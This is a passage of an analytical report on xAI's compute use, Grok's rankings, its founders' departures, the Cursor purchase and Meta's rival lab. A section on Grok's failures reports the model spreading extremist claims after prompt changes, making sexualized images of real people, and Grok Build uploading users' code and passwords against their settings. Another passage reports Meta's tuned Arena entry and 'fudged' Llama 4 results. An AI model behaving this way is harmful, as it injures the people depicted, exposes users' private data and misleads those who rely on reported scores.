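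The memo's figure may also mix several kinds of work. The Information describes training as "bursty", with GPUs busy during an experiment and quieter while researchers study the results. xAI was probably also doing a lot of reinforcement learning that spring, because Grok 4.5, released in July, was trained on hundreds of thousands of tasks, mostly in software engineering. If most of xAI's GPUs were doing reinforcement learning, 11% would be fairly normal compared with EngGPT2's post-training, but then it's hard to see why Nicolls was embarrassed.

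xAI has probably done much better on single large runs. Musk said that Grok-3 took ten times as much computing as Grok-2, and Colossus 1 opened with nearly seven times as many GPUs as Grok-2's cluster. At the same MFU, Grok-3 therefore needed about one and a half times as long. If Grok-2 took three months, Grok-3 took four and a half, which fits between September 2024 and its launch the following February. At a third of that MFU, the run would have lasted more than a year. The three months are a guess and the factor of ten comes from a launch event, but xAI could hardly have trained Grok-3 on time if its software had been as bad as the memo suggests.

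Wccftech blames immature software, and xAI's later decisions support this. In November 2026 Musk announced that the company had dropped JAX, Google's library for large-scale numerical computing, and SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. Engineers had rewritten all the reinforcement-learning and inference software in C and C++, which Musk said "took some extra time" (The News International, *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*).

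Engineers from Starlink helped with the rewrite, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). Musk thought Starlink's software for moving large volumes of data between space and the ground was well suited to AI training. Few other hardware buyers could call on such engineers. But xAI was replacing basic software in its fourth year, and new software usually has faults that only heavy use reveals.

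### Grok's record

xAI publishes little about how much compute its training takes. If Grok-2 ran for 90 days on 15,000 H100s at an MFU of 35%, it took about 4 × 10^25 operations, which would put Grok-3 at about 4 × 10^26. Grok 4 was probably slightly larger. Since the largest runs of 2025 exceeded 10^26, both were among the biggest that anyone had done.

Two independent indexes measure the capability of the models xAI built with its hardware. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines more than 45 benchmarks. The Intelligence Index is from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

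| Model | Release | Training | Standing at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | Two months, according to xAI | Well behind the best models |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | Roughly 4 × 10^25 operations | 131 on the ECI |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | Roughly 4 × 10^26 operations | Ahead of GPT-4o on xAI's own tests |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Probably slightly more than Grok-3 | About a month behind the ECI trend |
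| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | Tens of thousands of GB300s | 54 on the Intelligence Index; the leader had 60 |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | Further training on top of Grok 4.5 | 61 on the Intelligence Index; the leader had 63 |

Epoch AI's *Grok-2* reports a score for the model one point above that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. xAI also claimed that Grok-3 beat OpenAI's o3-mini, but an OpenAI employee objected to xAI's chart. xAI had used Grok's most common answer from 64 attempts at each question, without showing o3-mini's results under the same method.

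The best ECI score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, which lets us convert a gap in points into months. Measured this way, xAI has been between 1 month (in July 2025) and 11.5 months behind the trend. OpenAI has ranged from 1.6 months ahead to 5.7 months behind, and Google DeepMind from 0.6 months ahead to 7.2 months behind. xAI has therefore been close to the trend at times, but less consistently than either of them.

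xAI probably never set the record, because it never got ahead of the trend line. It could have led briefly, since a model can be the best available while everyone is below the trend. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The second-longest lead ever, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so any Grok lead was shorter. OpenAI released GPT-5 a month after Grok 4 came out.

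Over the next year xAI fell back. It released Grok 4.1, a modest update, on 17 November 2025. Google released Gemini 3 Pro the next day. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154, four points above GPT-5. By the summer of 2026 several other laboratories had caught up with xAI or passed it. Artificial Analysis (2026) counted six laboratories with a model scoring 51 or above in July, up from two before June. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that almost certainly had far fewer chips than xAI, scored 57 with Kimi K3, three points more than Grok 4.5.

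Musk called Grok 4.5 an "Opus-class model", after a family of Anthropic models. But according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), xAI did not claim to beat its rivals' largest and latest models. Five weeks later, Grok 4.6 did much better. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) puts it level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one point behind Claude Fable 5 and two behind Claude Opus 5. It scored 23 points higher than Grok 4.3.

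The recovery is the best evidence that xAI's money eventually bought capability. 9to5Mac reports that xAI credited Grok 4.6's gains to a longer supplemental training run, better engineering data and more reinforcement learning. Starting with Grok 4.5, xAI developed its models together with Cursor, whose records of programmers at work were one reason for buying it. But newer chips arrived at the same time, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from Cursor.

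Grok 4.6 was also cheap, at $6 per million output tokens, compared with $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $25 for Opus 5. On long office tasks it needed about 53 turns on average, compared with 103 for Opus 5. But Forkast found that it trailed on pure coding tests, scoring 65.9% on DeepSWE 1.1 against 73% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Fable 5. It led on CursorBench, but that result deserves less weight because the benchmark comes from Cursor.

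Fable 5 had been available since 9 June, which puts Grok 4.6 about two months behind on the Intelligence Index. Scores from different months aren't exactly comparable, because Artificial Analysis revises the index. The scores of Grok 4.5 and Fable 5 both rose by two points between July and August.

xAI released Grok 4.7 on 21 September. On 10 November Musk wrote that the next version, Grok 4.8, had finished pretraining and was in reinforcement learning. Asked how it compared with Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks before, he replied, "Not as good. Opus 5.5 is a masterpiece." He expected Grok 5 to pass it in two or three months. That would put xAI about four months behind Opus 5.5, and Musk's forecasts tend to be early: he had hoped to release Grok-3 in December 2024.

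Anthropic also released a new model, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* ranks it first on the Intelligence Index with a score of 65.

### Renting the chips to rivals

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic leased all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 GPUs and 300 megawatts of capacity. It wanted the site mainly for inference, to raise usage limits for Claude's paying customers. Mirae's analysts reported that xAI had already moved its main training work to Colossus 2. SpaceX also rents capacity to Google and to Reflection AI, an American start-up that develops open models.

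Mirae estimated that Colossus 1 could bring in $5 billion to $6 billion a year, or $2.60 to $3.10 per GPU-hour. It based this on typical rental rates, not the actual contract. SpaceX's prospectus lists Mirae among the banks handling its share sale, so Mirae had an interest in making the lease look good. At $42,000 a chip, the GPUs alone would have cost about $9 billion, which the rent would cover in under two years, before electricity and staff.

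The lease would have covered little more than half of the operating loss at SpaceX's AI business, which was $2.5 billion in the first quarter, or $10 billion at an annual rate. Tom's Hardware compares the rent with a smaller annual loss of about $6 billion and concludes that this one contract brought xAI close to breaking even. The AI business's loss halved in the second quarter. In October SpaceX surprised Wall Street by reporting a profit in its AI unit, which Lebanon24's *أكثر من 100 شركة تنضم إلى برنامج سبيس إكس للذكاء الفائق* attributes to the computing deals for the Memphis data centres.

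Critics see the lease as an admission that xAI couldn't use what it had bought. Anthropic can get good use out of machines that are hard to use for training, because inference doesn't require the chips to stay in step across the whole site. The lease also gave a competitor with better models capacity that xAI had advertised as its main advantage.

Mirae's analysts also estimated that $5 billion of computing capacity could earn Anthropic $15 billion. They based this on a suggestion by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a dollar spent on inference brings in about three dollars of revenue. If that is even roughly right, most of the value of xAI's chips goes to Anthropic, which has the better model and more customers. But the threefold figure is an industry-wide rule of thumb, and Anthropic has to pay its researchers out of what is left after computing costs.

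SpaceX can reply that renting was the better business. xAI did have a use for more chips in the autumn of 2026, because daily users of Grok Bot, its agent that works on its own cloud computer, rose from under 100,000 in early September to over 600,000 in late October. xAI then cut users' weekly limits. Teslarati's *Grok Bot users hit with weekly limits early* (2026) quotes Musk's explanation on 1 November that "the cost of serving Grok Bot was unsustainably high relative to revenue". Even if all 600,000 had paid about $200 a month for the most expensive package, they would have brought in $1.4 billion a year, less than a third of the low estimate for Colossus 1.

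The two explanations are compatible. A GPU is worth more to a laboratory with a popular model and good software than to one without, so both gain when the weaker one rents its chips to the other. The profit is therefore weak evidence about the laboratory, because a property company with the same GPUs could have signed the same lease. A better sign will be whether xAI keeps its newest chips for its own training as Colossus 2 fills up.

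### Grok's failures and xAI's release controls

xAI's record on testing and release is easier to judge from outside than its MFU, because Grok has failed in public. In May 2025 it began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives along with each question. It promised to publish its prompts, have staff review every change, and monitor Grok around the clock.

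On 4 July Musk, who had wanted to fix answers he considered too liberal, announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Four days later Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI released Grok 4 the next day and apologized that weekend. It blamed new code outside the model, which had led Grok to echo extremist posts for about 16 hours.

If both explanations are true, someone at xAI twice changed how Grok behaved for millions of people, and no test caught the result. The review that xAI had promised in May either didn't cover the July change or didn't work. xAI could afford a few testers, who cost almost nothing next to a cluster, but it lacked a settled procedure for deciding who could change Grok and who could stop a change.

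By November 2025, xAI showed signs of a more regular process. It tested Grok 4.1 on part of its live traffic for two weeks and had users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. But around the time of that update, users found Grok ranking Musk as the world's top human. Blind comparisons show which answers people like, and aren't designed to catch this kind of bias.

The next failure did more harm. From December 2025 users got Grok to make sexualized images of real women and children from ordinary photographs, and this time xAI had no rogue prompt to blame. Its first response, on 9 January 2026, was to restrict image generation in Grok's replies on X to paying subscribers, but the feature was still free in Grok's own app. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia the day after that.

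In July 2026 the outside researcher Tinh Dang found that xAI's programming tool, Grok Build, was uploading users' entire code repositories, including passwords and files they had told it not to open. It did this even when users had turned off the setting that let xAI use their data. xAI stopped the uploads that day, and Musk promised to delete the data.

xAI does have a written safety policy. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 sets numerical limits for release. Grok must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, on subjects such as biological weapons, and must lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. The first is a real constraint if the questions are good, but the second is very loose. Both limits concern dangers that experts worry about for future models, and neither would have caught the failures above. xAI had also released Grok 4 a month earlier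 without the report on safety tests that its main competitors usually publish, and supplied one only in August.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Musk once helped to fund, gave xAI a D in its *AI Safety Index* in July 2025 and again that December. Anthropic got the best grade both times, a C+. The institute relies heavily on what companies disclose, so secrecy lowers a company's grade, as bad practice does. The top grade of C+ suggests that older laboratories haven't solved safety either, but xAI was still behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the three with the longest experience.

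Newer grades may look better, since xAI presented Grok 4.7 as a safer model, according to *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026). Musk planned a "soft rollout" of Grok 4.8 to Grok Bot users first, to "see how it goes". Releasing to a small group first is ordinary good practice. But these bots work inside their users' tools and apps at all hours, according to xAI's *Grok Voice 3.0*, so a fault could do more damage than a bad answer in a chat.

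## Whether researchers who were hired away stayed and delivered

Musk founded xAI with 11 researchers whose job was to build its models. All 11 had reportedly left by the end of March 2026, three years after the company began. They had taken xAI from nothing to about a month behind the frontier trend with Grok 4, so the hiring worked for a while. It's less clear whether xAI could have kept them, or how much of their know-how it retained.

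### The founding team

The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) ranks the founders among the most accomplished researchers in AI. Jimmy Ba, who taught at the University of Toronto, had co-written the 2014 paper on Adam, which became a standard method of adjusting a model's parameters. At Google, Christian Szegedy had helped invent batch normalization, which made deep networks easier to train. Greg Yang of Microsoft had worked out how to choose the settings for a large model by testing small ones, a valuable skill for a new laboratory because it reduces the need for full-sized experiments.

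According to Asia Business Daily's *All 11 xAI Co-Founders Leave Company After Three Years*, Ross Nordeen had managed technical programs for Tesla's self-driving team. At xAI, he reported directly to Musk.

Several of the 11 founders Musk hired already knew each other's work, though the group was not an established team. Igor Babuschkin, Manuel Kroiss and Toby Pohlen had all worked on AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached the top level of the video game StarCraft II in 2019. Tony Wu and Guodong Zhang had earned their doctorates at Toronto, where Ba taught. Babuschkin had also co-written the work on tuning large models with Yang.

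Much less is known about how Musk persuaded them. The Next Web mentions the resources he could provide and the project's ambition. Ownership probably mattered too, since start-up founders normally receive shares. The founders' stakes aren't public, but when SpaceX took over xAI at a valuation of $250 billion, even a 0.1% stake would have become $250 million in SpaceX shares.

Each date below is when a founder announced their departure or the press reported it. Some outlets count 12 founders because they include Musk.

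| Founder | Came from | Known for, or role at xAI | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | OpenAI | Infrastructure | June 2024 |
| Christian Szegedy | Google | Batch normalization | February 2025 |
| Igor Babuschkin | Google DeepMind | Chief engineer | August 2025 |
| Greg Yang | Microsoft | Tuning large models by testing small ones | January 2026 |
| Tony Wu | Google | Led the reasoning team | 10 February 2026 |
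| Jimmy Ba | University of Toronto | Adam | Within a day of Wu |
| Toby Pohlen | Google DeepMind | Led Macrohard, the office-work agent | 26 February 2026 |
| Guodong Zhang | Google DeepMind | Led Imagine, the image and video generator | 12 March 2026 |
| Zihang Dai | Google | Language models that handle long texts | By mid-March 2026 |
| Manuel Kroiss | Google DeepMind | Led pretraining | March 2026 |
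| Ross Nordeen | Tesla | Musk's operations aide | 27 March 2026 |

Pohlen's exact departure date comes from a minor source, AI Directory's *Most xAI original co-founders have left since 2023* (2026). The evidence for the last two departures is indirect. Kroiss had told people he was leaving, and Nordeen's xAI badge disappeared from his X profile.

Four founders left during the company's first 34 months. The other seven left within eight weeks of SpaceX's takeover on 2 February 2026.

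### The reasons they gave

The early departures are weak evidence about xAI. Kosic returned to OpenAI 13 months after leaving it, taking whatever he had learned at xAI with him. Babuschkin started an investment firm, and Yang cited his health.

Accounts of the later departures conflict. Musk wrote that reorganizing xAI to work faster "unfortunately required parting ways with some people", according to Dagens' *Half of xAI’s cofounders are gone*. This implies that he pushed some of the cofounders out. He also told staff that some people suit the early stage of a company better than the later ones, according to a New York Times report that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites.

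The Next Web reports that Ba resigned amid tensions over demands to improve the models. Its earlier article, *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again*, relays insiders' complaints about burnout and Musk's management style. Ba and Wu both thanked Musk in public. Vahid Kazemi, another member of the technical staff, complained that "all AI labs are building the exact same thing, and it's boring".

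None of this evidence is very good. Anonymous insiders may have grudges, and people who leave with shares in the company have a reason to avoid criticizing it. But the reports of burnout fit with SemiAnalysis's finding the year before, which linked xAI's high turnover to its long working hours.

Poor results may also have driven people away. The Next Web describes engineers who had joined xAI expecting to work at the frontier and were frustrated to be chasing competitors. Nine of the 11 founders were still at xAI when it released Grok 4 in July 2025, and eight were still there when Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it that November, so their later departures can't explain why xAI fell behind. Losing Babuschkin, the chief engineer, in August may have contributed, but it is hard to blame the slide on one departure.

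### How other laboratories compare

SignalFire, a venture capital firm that analyses people's careers, estimated in its 2025 *State of Tech Talent Report* that Anthropic still employed 80% of its recruits after two years. The figure was 78% for Google DeepMind, 67% for OpenAI and 64% for Meta.

By this measure, xAI's founders looked normal at first. Nine of the 11 (82%) were still there after two years, in March 2025, but a year later none were. Founders usually own far more of a company than other staff do, so we would expect them to stay longer.

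xAI's loss of founders was unusually fast and complete compared with other laboratories. OpenAI had lost eight of its 11 founders by August 2024, including Musk, but that took nearly nine years. All seven of Anthropic's founders were still there at the end of 2025, nearly five years after they started the company.

The founders made up less than 1% of xAI's staff of more than 1,200 in 2025, but their departures may have led others to leave. Kim and Kim (2026), in *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention*, used US Census records to study how a founder's departure affects the remaining staff. Founders often leave because a company is already in trouble, so they focused on founders who had died prematurely. Staff turnover rose significantly after a founder's departure, and it rose more in older and larger start-ups and among employees who had worked with the founder for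 longer.

About a dozen senior engineers had also left xAI by mid-March 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The effect could be stronger there than in Kim and Kim's data, because a living founder can recruit former colleagues. But Musk, xAI's best-known founder, stayed, so anyone who had joined to work for him still could.

### Musk's rebuilding of xAI

xAI had already cut about 500 data annotators in September 2025, from what was then its largest division. The day after Wu's resignation in February 2026, Musk told staff that he was organizing the company into four areas: Grok's chatbot and voice product, coding, Imagine, and Macrohard. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) quotes his reasoning: "If you are moving faster, you will be the leader."

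Two of the four areas lost their leaders within about a month. Pohlen left Macrohard weeks after Musk had put him in charge, and Zhang left Imagine on 12 March. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reports that Musk admitted that day that xAI hadn't been built right and wrote that it was "being rebuilt from the foundations up".

By then the SpaceX and Tesla staff auditing xAI were reportedly looking for underperformers. The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"* cites a Financial Times report that calls the auditors "problem solvers". Experienced managers from a rocket or car company can tell whether a project is late or a team has no clear task, but they would find it harder to judge whether a slow line of research is worth continuing. Such an audit may encourage researchers to choose safer projects.

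Musk and a colleague also reread rejected xAI applications to find talented people, and Musk apologized to those who hadn't got an offer or even an interview. If there were many of them, xAI had made poor use of the time when its founders' names still attracted applicants.

The changes continued after the founders left. In April the finance chief, Anthony Armstrong, left and Nicolls took over as president. In May xAI reorganized the Grok team and laid off another ten people, and Musk announced that xAI would stop being a separate company.

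Musk even changed the leadership of construction, the part of xAI with the best record. The Information's *SpaceX Shakes Up Data Center Leadership After Aggressive Build-Out* reports that he replaced several data-centre leaders with executives from SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses after some concerns about civil engineering. After the October renaming, the company laid off around 60 people who worked on Imagine, most of the team, according to The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. Imagine had been one of the four core areas in February.

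Musk has replied that Tesla went through a similar process. The Next Web adds that Tesla was months from insolvency when it launched the Model 3, and that SpaceX lost three rockets before its fourth flight succeeded. Both became leaders in their industries. If Musk's companies normally grow by scrapping an early version and replacing many of the people, the founders' departure was part of that method and may not count against it.

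The best evidence that hired researchers' contributions can outlast their departure is that xAI's models improved after the founders left, and Grok 4.6 came close to the leading models in August. The company has since dropped Google's JAX, which probably removed some of what the founders had brought, since most of them had come from Google or DeepMind.

But the new team inherited trained models, data and years of test results from the founders, and it had Cursor's help. Outsiders can't tell how much of the recovery came from the old team's work.

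The Next Web argues that Musk's tolerance for risk and fast iteration produces extraordinary results in hardware but works less well in AI research, where the most valuable people have plenty of alternatives and little patience for instability. A car company that loses its engineers still keeps its designs, factories and tooling, but more of an AI laboratory's know-how is tacit and leaves with its researchers.

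In March, Musk said that Grok was behind its competitors in coding and that xAI aimed to close the gap by mid-2026, which allows a partial check on its progress. Grok 4.6 narrowed the gap but had not closed it by August. That is still a much better result than the turmoil in March suggested.

### How skilled people perform after a move

One researcher's contribution to a language model is hard to measure, so the best evidence on what happens when skilled people change employers comes from other professions.

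Groysberg, Lee and Nanda studied stock analysts in *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008). Their data covered 1,052 star analysts at 78 US investment banks from 1988 to 1996, according to their 2004 *Harvard Business Review* article. They defined a star as an analyst whom *Institutional Investor* magazine ranked among the best in the industry during those years.

Stars who changed employers did worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years. It was steepest for those who moved alone or joined a less capable firm. Those who moved between equally capable firms did worse for two years. Stars who joined a more capable firm or brought teammates with them showed no significant decline.

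Groysberg and his colleagues found that about 36% of the star analysts who changed banks left their new employer within three years, and another 29% left in the two years after that. Investment banking is famous for poaching, but xAI lost its whole founding team in about three years.

If AI researchers resemble analysts, a company should hire people who already work together, expect less from a star who comes alone, and have good data, software and colleagues ready for the newcomers. xAI only partly met these conditions. Some founders had worked together, though mostly years earlier, and in early 2023 the company had no capabilities of its own to offer. By 2025 it had more chips than almost anyone, so researchers who joined then were moving to a stronger employer in at least that respect.

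The comparison with analysts has limits, and the Harvard Business Review article warns against overgeneralizing. Analysts work in small groups, while a frontier model is the work of hundreds of people. Analysts' rankings also depend partly on reputation, which may suffer after a move even if their work is just as good, and AI researchers have no annual ranking. Banks may also have hired whole teams only when the teams were exceptional, which would make hiring them together look more effective than it is.

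Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano got around part of this problem in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006) by studying heart surgeons. Many surgeons operate at more than one hospital in the same period, so the same surgeon's results can be compared between hospitals. They used data on 38,577 operations by 203 surgeons at 43 Pennsylvania hospitals in the mid-1990s, and measured quality by patients' death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were.

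Surgeons' results at a hospital improved as they did more operations there, but extra operations at other hospitals made no significant difference. Huckman and Pisano suggested that this was because surgeons came to know a particular hospital's staff and equipment.

For an AI laboratory, this means that ten years of experience at DeepMind may be less useful on a new cluster with new colleagues, at least at first. Researchers can regain their effectiveness by practicing in the new place, but only if they stay long enough. xAI's frequent reorganizations probably interrupted that practice.

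AI researchers' skills are easier to move than surgeons' because researchers can use the same open software anywhere and can often rebuild a familiar tool from memory, while surgeons can't take an operating theatre with them or quickly copy one. But AI researchers regain lost familiarity more slowly, because a pretraining team may get only one or two full-sized runs a year, while surgeons get a result after every operation.

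### Buying Cursor whole

In March 2026 xAI hired two senior people from Cursor, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, who both reported directly to Musk. About five weeks later SpaceX had an option to buy Cursor. It announced the $60 billion purchase on 16 June (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX to acquire vibe coding startup Cursor for $60B*) and completed it on 14 August (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*).

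SpaceX paid about twice the $29.3 billion at which investors had valued Cursor the previous November. Even if Cursor had 1,000 employees, that would be $60 million for each. Most of the money must therefore have paid for the product, its customers and its records of programmers at work. But the purchase also gave xAI a team that had already built a successful product together, and teams like that kept up their performance in the analysts' study.

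Unlike analysts who move together, most members of an acquired team didn't choose their new employer. In *Organizational Mismatch*, Kim (2020) tested whether this matters, using US Census records of about 3,700 purchases of young high-tech companies between 1990 and 2011, which brought some 230,000 employees into the buying firms. He compared these employees with 1.6 million regular hires at the same firms in the same year, matching workers by pay, age and sex.

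In the first year, 34% of the acquired workers left, compared with 12% of the ordinary hires. The gap later shrank, presumably because the people who fitted in badly had already gone. Kim excluded the founders and earliest employees because they might have had a say in the sale, but including them gave similar results.

He also compared how start-up-like each buyer and the company it acquired were, based on whether people who had left them earlier tended to join start-ups or established firms. Acquired workers whose old company was more start-up-like than the buyer were about 50% more likely to leave in the first year than other acquired workers. The same mismatch had almost no effect on departures among ordinary hires, who had known what they were joining.

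The best-paid quarter of acquired workers was especially likely to leave, but only from the second year on. Kim suspects they were waiting for their shares to vest. This is probably the most worrying result for an AI laboratory, because it would be buying a company to get its most skilled people.

Kim's data don't separate resignations from dismissals or engineers from other staff, and they end long before the current market for AI researchers. More unemployment among leavers would suggest dismissals, but he found no major difference between the two groups. The acquired employees at Cursor also had more warning than most, because they had worked with xAI since April and everyone knew about SpaceX's option.

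If Cursor's staff leave at Kim's average rate, about a third will be gone by August 2027, though that share could change. In the published version of his work, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, Kim found a smaller gap in departure rates between acquired and ordinary workers when the founders stayed, employees had been at the start-up longer, or the buyer kept it as a separate unit.

Cursor meets some of these conditions but not others. Its co-founder, Michael Truell, has become xAI's chief product officer, which should help. Cursor's developer started only in 2022, so few of its employees have been there for long. It is legally a subsidiary, but its staff joined the xAI team, and there is little reason to expect Musk to leave them alone, given his record in 2026. SpaceX shares have also lost half their value since June, which gives people less reason to stay until their shares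 vest.

Kim's work also gives some support to Musk's view that companies learn from their first attempts. Among firms that bought several start-ups, each earlier purchase cut later departures by about 0.9 percentage points when buyer and start-up were badly matched, against an average departure rate of roughly 60%. At that rate, lowering departures by ten points would take more than ten purchases, and SpaceX has made few.

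Keeping an acquired team separate has a drawback too. Cursor's staff can teach their methods to other xAI employees only by working with them, and that kind of mixing tends to make acquired staff leave.

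## How other wealthy buyers of AI talent and hardware have fared

In 2025 Meta tried something close to what Musk had tried two years earlier, hiring researchers away from the leading laboratories and giving them more chips than almost anyone else had. Five start-ups each raised more than a billion dollars between 2022 and 2026, four of them led by people from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The results of all six companies help show how typical xAI's record was.

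### Why Meta started again

Meta had both money and experience in early 2025. It had run an AI research laboratory since 2013, and its engineers had created PyTorch, the software most AI researchers use. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had said in January 2024 that the company would own about 350,000 H100s by the end of that year, more than three times as many as Colossus 1 opened with. Meta also had its own family of downloadable models, Llama.

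Llama 4 came out in April 2025 and disappointed people almost immediately. Meta had advertised second place on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, but it had entered a version tuned for conversation. The version the public could download came 32nd. Meta had also previewed a much larger model, Behemoth, which it then postponed and has not released. AFP later judged that Llama had lagged behind the rest of the industry (ETV Bharat, *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition*, 2026).

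Part of the trouble was that Meta had lost experienced researchers. By May 2025 only three of the 14 researchers who wrote the first Llama paper in 2023 still worked there, and several of the others had joined the French start-up Mistral. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later told the Financial Times that the team had "fudged" the Llama 4 results a little, and that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun had left Meta by then, after a reorganization that reduced his influence, so he wasn't neutral.

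Llama 4 is evidence against the view that compute is enough. Meta had several times as many GPUs as xAI, though it needed many of them to choose posts and advertisements. Llama 4 was still received less well than xAI's Grok-3, which had come out two months earlier. Llama 4 is also evidence against the view that an organization's age is an advantage in itself, because Meta had lost its know-how in about two years.

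### What Meta bought

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta as part of the deal. At the end of that month Zuckerberg announced a new division led by Wang, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and named 11 researchers he had hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the same number Musk had at the start of xAI.

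Altman claimed that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and a Meta executive replied that only a few senior people had offers on that scale. Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, reportedly turned down $125 million over four years from Meta, then accepted about $250 million.

Some people refused Meta's offers. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, wouldn't sell Meta his start-up, Safe Superintelligence, although his co-founder Daniel Gross left to join Meta. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly declined a package that could have been worth $1.5 billion over six years, a figure Meta disputed. He joined Meta two months later, so a refusal may not be final.

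Meta found it harder to keep people than to hire them. At least two recruits returned to OpenAI within weeks, including Ethan Knight, whom Musk had earlier moved from Tesla to xAI. Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT, reportedly threatened to return to OpenAI, and Meta soon made him the new laboratory's chief scientist. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division but spared the small group around Wang that was building the next model. LeCun announced his departure the following month.

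Meta's investment in Scale also damaged the company. Google and OpenAI, both important customers, cut back their work with Scale because they didn't want a competitor to own half of the company preparing their data. Within weeks, Scale laid off 14% of its staff. This may not have bothered Zuckerberg much if he mainly wanted to hire Wang.

Meta spent about $72 billion on buildings and machines in 2025, far more than the Scale deal cost and nearly six times what SpaceX spent on AI that year. In January 2026 Meta planned to spend $115 billion to $135 billion that year. These totals cover the whole company, including the computers behind its social networks. Unlike xAI, which never had comparable income, Meta could pay for most of this without asking investors, because it took in about $200 billion in 2025, almost all from advertising.

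### How close Muse came to the leaders

The new laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, a little over nine months after Zuckerberg announced the division. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presented the model as a first step towards larger ones. Three months later, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* reported major gains in coding and in using computers and other tools.

By mid-July Artificial Analysis counted Meta among four laboratories that had come within single digits of first place since early June. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was weaker at programming, scoring 69 on a separate index of coding agents, against 76 for Grok 4.5 and 80 for the leader, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it cost 26 cents per task, compared with $2.75 for Claude Fable 5.

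The cleanest comparison comes from a single edition of the Intelligence Index, version 4.3, for which Artificial Analysis published these six best scores in September:

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 50 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 47 |

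Meta was five points behind the two leaders and two points behind Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June, so it trailed by at least about three months. Grok 4.6 had been level with GPT-5.6 Sol in August but didn't make the top six in this edition, which put Meta ahead of xAI about 14 months after Meta started again.

On 12 October Meta announced two larger models, Muse Wonder and Wonder Full. The Straits Times' *Meta says its new AI models on par with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg as saying the new class of models "brings us to the frontier", a claim that independent tests only partly support.

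Two weeks after the launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to version 5 of its index. Anthropic and OpenAI models took the first five places, with Claude Opus 5.5 scoring 58, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. If Muse Wonder had been tested by then, it scored no more than 50, at least eight points behind Claude Opus 5.5.

About 60% of version 5 uses questions or answers that developers can't see, which makes it harder to train a model for the test. The gap between the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) and the overall leader widened from 3 points to 12. The older tests may have made laboratories that are catching up look closer to the leader than they were, possibly including Meta and xAI.

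Voters on Arena like Muse Wonder more. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese summary of Arena's rankings, puts it fourth overall in the last full week of November with 1,512 points, 15 behind Gemini 4 Carbon. Arena's points work like chess ratings, in which a lead of d points means that voters should prefer the stronger model with this probability:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For d = 15 the result is about 0.52, so voters would choose Gemini's answer over Muse Wonder's 52 times in 100. But the same ranking puts Claude Opus 4.6, from February, one point above Claude Fable 5.2, which had topped the Intelligence Index earlier that month. Votes on ordinary conversations evidently don't separate the best models well. Meta did less well in programming, a more demanding subject. In mid-November IT之家 listed Wonder Full eighth for building web pages, 115 points behind the leader, so it would lose to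 the leader about two times in three.

Meta also returned to open models, publishing *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) three days after Wonder. In November it added Muse Ember, a model for repetitive work that costs 10 cents per million input tokens, according to PYMNTS.

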